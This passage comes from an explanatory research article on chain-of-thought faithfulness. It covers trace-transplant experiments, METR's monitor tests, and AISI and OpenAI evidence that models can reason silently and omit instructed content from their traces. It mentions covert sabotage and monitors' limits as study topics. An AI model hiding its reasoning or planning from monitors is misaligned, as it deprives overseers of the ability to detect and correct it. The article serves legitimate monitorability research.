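Resistance is just as ambiguous. A recipient that keeps its usual answer may have ignored the trace, checked and corrected it, or held its answer too firmly for the trace to change it. Giving the recipient correct traces on questions it usually gets wrong helps to separate these cases. A model that ignores traces does no better with correct ones, while a model that checks them improves with correct traces and resists incorrect ones. A model with a strong prior answer resists any trace that contradicts that answer, whether or not the trace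 is correct, as Qwen3-1.7B did with some of R1-14B's traces.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Transplants test whether a trace is sufficient to move an answer, meaning that supplying the trace changes the recipient's answer. To test whether a trace is necessary, meaning that the model could not have reached its answer without writing it, researchers remove the trace. For instance, they compare a model's accuracy when it reasons first with its accuracy when it must answer immediately.

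An invented model shows how far apart the two can be. It settles on an answer to a yes-or-no question as soon as it has read the prompt, then writes several paragraphs in support of that answer. When the trace closes, it reads off whatever conclusion the paragraphs support. Each cell gives the probability of the altered question's answer:

| | No trace | Trace for the original question | Trace for the altered question |
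|---|---|---|---|
| **Original question** | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| **Altered question** | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.96 |

The natural indirect effect is 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92, almost the whole of the total effect, 0.93. The natural direct effect is only 0.02. In a narrow sense, these four cells show that the edit acts on the answer almost entirely through the written reasoning. But the edit still raises the probability from 0.04 to 0.94 with no trace at all, so the model found its answer before it wrote anything, and the written reasoning only carried that answer to the end.

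Real models can come close to this. On the medical calculations, gpt-oss-20b gained nothing from its own traces but followed bad traces.

In the opposite case, a model depends on its own written reasoning but rejects foreign traces. Suppose it solves 5% of a set of competition problems when it must answer at once and 80% when it reasons first. Given an open trace with a wrong solution, it finds the mistake, starts again and still solves 78%. The transplant lowers its accuracy by only two percentage points, although nearly all of its correct answers depend on written reasoning.

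A failed necessity test means that a model can reach its answer without the trace, but the model may still use the trace when it has one. Someone who can add two numbers in their head may still do the sum on paper and give the answer they wrote down. Bürger and colleagues therefore kept only cases in which the model almost never reached its answer without reasoning. In those cases the trace must contribute to the answer, even if it leaves things out.

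### Two views of a model that corrects the trace

Paul and colleagues treat resistance as unfaithfulness. They describe GPT-4 as unfaithful when it keeps its answer after a counterfactual trace, and they interpret the experiments by Lanham and colleagues the same way when a model ignores mistakes in its trace. If the written steps determine the answer, then different steps should lead to a different answer, so an answer that stays the same however the steps are changed was not determined by them. A person monitoring the model also wants to predict its answer from its trace, and can't if the model doesn't reliably follow the trace.

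The same behaviour can also count as competent reasoning. A student who redoes a calculation after seeing that someone else's working uses the wrong numbers is not ignoring the working. GPT-4 did much the same when it corrected the altered steps on GSM8K. If a measure treats this as a fault, a model that accepts any argument gets the best score. Paul and colleagues warn that their measure doesn't evaluate the model's real internal reasoning.

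The reverse swap pairs the altered problem with the original trace. On GSM8K it lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 1.0 point and GPT-4's by 30.0, with accuracy apparently measured against the original answer. The usual swap had lowered ChatGPT's accuracy far more than GPT-4's. In both swaps, then, ChatGPT mostly followed the trace, while GPT-4 gave more weight to the problem. Neither swap shows whether a model that resists the trace has corrected it or ignored it.

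In a weaker model, a similar score probably has a different cause. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat lost only 1.4 points on GSM8K when GPT-4's altered traces replaced GPT-4's original ones, while the version without chat training lost 27.5. It seems unlikely that such a small chat model was catching errors that ChatGPT missed. Paul and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may discourage faithful reasoning.

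The disagreement is partly about what a trace includes. When a recipient corrects an open trace in writing, its answer still depends on written reasoning, but on the steps it has just written rather than those the experimenter supplied. When a recipient departs from a closed trace, it has written nothing new, so something other than the text must have produced the answer. Resistance to a closed trace is therefore much better evidence against reliance than resistance to an open one. This argument assumes that the recipient can't check the trace silently, an assumption that is becoming less safe for the strongest models.

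### Traces as scratchpads

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that most safety work doesn't need traces to be faithful in every detail. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* treats the trace as a scratchpad that helps a model with tasks that need planning or working memory, not as a complete account of the model's thinking. On this view, the trace should be most informative when the model needs it, and a model correcting mistakes in the trace would be unsurprising.

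METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B mathematics problems that each model had failed all ten times it tried them, along with a cue that encoded the answer. The answers were whole numbers, which made guessing impractical, so a model that got one right must have used the cue. The 131 cues ranged from plain statements to small puzzles. In one, a software change note gives the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

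METR measured how often each model could work out a cue's answer without any trace. It called the cue trivial if the rate was at least 99%, and said the cue required a trace if the rate was at most 1%. Three cues from Anthropic's earlier disclosure tests, including the Stanford professor's opinion, were trivial for every model. A model has little need to write about a cue it can use in one step, so low disclosure rates on such cues are weak evidence about harder tasks.

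METR then judged the traces by two standards. The strict one requires the model to acknowledge the cue. The relaxed one also accepts a trace that shows every major step, even if it misstates where the steps came from. For example, suppose the cue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2. If the model claims to remember from a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and later adds 7, its trace fails the strict standard but passes the relaxed one. Among 21,272 runs with cues that required a trace, METR found three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard.

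METR also had o3 guess from the question, the trace and the final output whether a model had used a cue. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that had, and about 99% even when the cue was trivial. It cleared 96.2% of the runs without a cue, but if only one run in 100 used a cue, about four in five of the runs it flagged would be false positives. METR also had to use a prompt that it calls rather unnatural to make the models use the cues reliably, and it acknowledges that the prompt may have made them mention the cues more often.

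A trace can be informative without being sufficient or necessary. The invented model that settles its answer before writing still produces traces from which anyone could predict that answer. METR's results therefore don't measure how much a model relies on its trace. They do suggest that monitors can learn a lot from traces that fail a disclosure test, and that missing steps are rarest on tasks a model can't do without writing. METR expects much dangerous planning, such as covert sabotage, to be complex enough that a model would have to write it out.

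### Controls for a transplant

Each competing explanation predicts a different result when the experimenter changes one part of the transplant. The table lists the main controls with invented results. In the example, a model solves 85% of 200 arithmetic word problems in ordinary runs. A program changes the numbers in each problem, and the same model writes traces for the altered versions. The experimenter then places each trace, closed and complete, after the original problem. The last two columns give the share of answers that match the altered problem (the donor's answer) and the share that match the original. The rest match neither.

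| Condition | Explanation it can rule out | Donor's answer | Original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor trace, closed and complete | (main result) | 80% | 9% |
| No trace | The recipient already favoured the donor's answer | 2% | 31% |
| The model's own second sample for the original problem, closed | Inserting any trace disturbs the recipient | 2% | 84% |
| A different trace with the same answer, taken from an unrelated problem | The stated answer alone explains the result | 37% | 20% |
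| Donor trace with the answer stripped | The recipient only copies a stated answer | 52% | 14% |
| Correct trace with the answer stripped | The recipient ignores traces | 1% | 79% |
| Donor trace with the answer stripped, question removed | The recipient needs the question to reach the donor's answer | 60% | 1% |
| Donor trace with the answer stripped, in the user's message after the problem | The recipient follows the trace only because it appears as its own reasoning | 35% | 27% |
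| Donor trace with the answer stripped, left open | The recipient can't correct the trace when it has room to write | 21% | 63% |

The recipient almost never gives the donor's answer without a trace, so prior preference can't explain the 80%. When the recipient is given a second trace sampled from itself, its accuracy is 84%, close to the usual 85%, so pasting in a closed trace does no harm in itself.

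Copying the stated answer explains part of the result. The model gives the donor's answer in 2% of runs without a trace, 80% with the complete trace, and 52% when the stated answer is removed from the trace. An unrelated trace that ends in the same number yields 37%. The steps alone thus seem to add 50 points and the stated answer alone 35. These add up to more than the 78 points that the complete trace adds, so in some runs either would evidently have been enough.

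The recipient gives the donor's answer in 60% of runs when the question is removed and in 52% when it is present. The trace therefore contains most of what the recipient needs, and the numbers in the original question only sometimes lead it to a different answer. Moving the trace from the recipient's reasoning to the user's message lowers the share from 52% to 35%. The trace comes after the problem in both conditions, so a preference for recent text is unlikely to explain the drop. Most of the 17 points probably come from the recipient giving more weight to text that appears as its own reasoning.

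Leaving the trace open has the largest effect, raising the share of original answers from 14% to 63%. The recipient therefore often abandons the donor's numbers when it can write more. It isn't simply ignoring inserted text, because a correct trace raises its accuracy from 31% to 79%. The experimenter should still read some of the continuations, because one that identifies the mismatched numbers shows the recipient correcting the trace, while one that restarts the problem without comment may involve no checking.

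This model needs written reasoning for most of its correct answers, since its accuracy is 54 points lower without a trace. It also uses the steps it receives, and it corrects many bad ones when it has the chance. A reader who saw only the first row would conclude that the model accepts whatever steps it is given, while the last row alone would suggest that it ignores its trace. The invented model that settles its answers early could also score 80% in the first row, but it would solve nearly as many problems without a trace as with one, so a simple no-trace control would be enough to tell the two models apart.

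The controls are valid only if the experimenter drew the traces at random rather than for their answers. They also can't show that the recipient model would ever have written such a trace after that question.

Each control can multiply the cost of the experiment, so experimenters may be tempted to leave them out. If money is short, the empty trace and the stripped answer are the best value because they test for prior preference and copying, the most common reasons for a large effect that has little to do with the reasoning. With an open trace, the correct-trace control matters more, because a null result is then likely and the experimenter needs to know whether the recipient read the text at all.

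### How far results from small open models carry over

Results on sufficiency and necessity probably don't carry over equally well from small models to frontier ones. The evidence on necessity is better because researchers can test it without seeing the hidden trace, by comparing a model's answers with reasoning on and off.

Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, did this with 11 models from six families. They encoded an answer in five kinds of puzzle, each at three levels of difficulty, and measured necessity as decoding accuracy with a trace minus accuracy when the model had to answer immediately. Nearly every model decoded nearly all the puzzles with a trace. When they had to answer immediately, two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and OLMo3-32B, could decode almost none. Most of the others could still solve short deductive puzzles, and Claude Opus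 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could also solve puzzles based on multiplying large numbers.

Those multiplication puzzles are easier than they look, because they ask only for the remainder when a product such as 381 × 350 is divided by 4, which depends on just the last two digits of each number. This may be why the models did about as well with five-digit numbers as with three-digit ones, and it means the puzzles don't show that a model can do long multiplication silently. Some of the gap between models also comes from runs in which a model gave no answer when it had to reply at once. Dhoot and Hao excluded these runs from their main figures and counted them as errors in a second analysis, and the results were broadly similar. The comparison still shows that a result about whether a model needs its trace applies only to that model and that kind of task, since a 120-billion-parameter open model can depend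 on its trace for puzzles that a closed model solves in one step.

The strongest models now do much more without writing out their reasoning. Tests before release indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

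AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without written steps. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over traces of tens of thousands of words. Because the omission tests used explicit instructions, they don't measure how often models leave content out unprompted.

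In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI found that models can do more without a written trace when they are built on a base model (one trained only to predict text) with lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts the next token better. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also increase a model's control over what its trace contains. The researchers call the abilities to work without a trace and to control its contents imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up.

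A year earlier, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (2025) was more reassuring. It found that reinforcement learning at the scale of that time did not appear to meaningfully degrade monitorability. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. Whether a model needs its written reasoning therefore depends on how much the user lets it write, as well as on the model and the task.

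In the December 2026 post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover collects evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at solving problems without a written trace, and asks every frontier company to publish how the two are related in its models. draganover also notes a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which reuses the same layers several times. That would let the model do more computation before each token, and might explain part of its lead on problems solved without written steps.

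These findings make it harder to interpret a recipient's resistance to a transplanted trace. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem silently might also check a short closed trace silently, then give its own answer. Its resistance therefore may not mean that it ignored the trace, and closing the trace may not have prevented further reasoning. These experiments need a control with no trace, and problems hard enough that the recipient fails them without written reasoning.

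Sufficiency may carry over better, though evidence from frontier models is thin. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) transplanted traces from frontier models, with the final answer removed, into recipients whose own reasoning was switched off. On the mathematics set MATH, every recipient reused traces from OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Opus with little loss of accuracy. Traces from OpenAI's Astra were more compressed, and only the strong recipients recovered nearly all of Astra's accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano fell furthest short. A small recipient may therefore fail with a frontier model's trace because it can't fill in the missing steps, so its failure doesn't show that the trace was useless to the model that wrote it. The study doesn't isolate compression as the cause, because the donors' traces also differed in correctness, content and style. The recipients also received the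 traces as ordinary context, so the experiment can't show how they would treat the text as their own reasoning.

A model's reliance on its trace can also change with further training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. A model could in principle earn this reward by writing better rationalisations, since those are informative too. But in models whose traces had not been degraded beforehand, the training also made the trace more relevant to the final answer. Training like this, or training with the opposite effect, may change how a model responds to a transplant even if its name and size stay the same, so a result from one version needs to be retested on the next.
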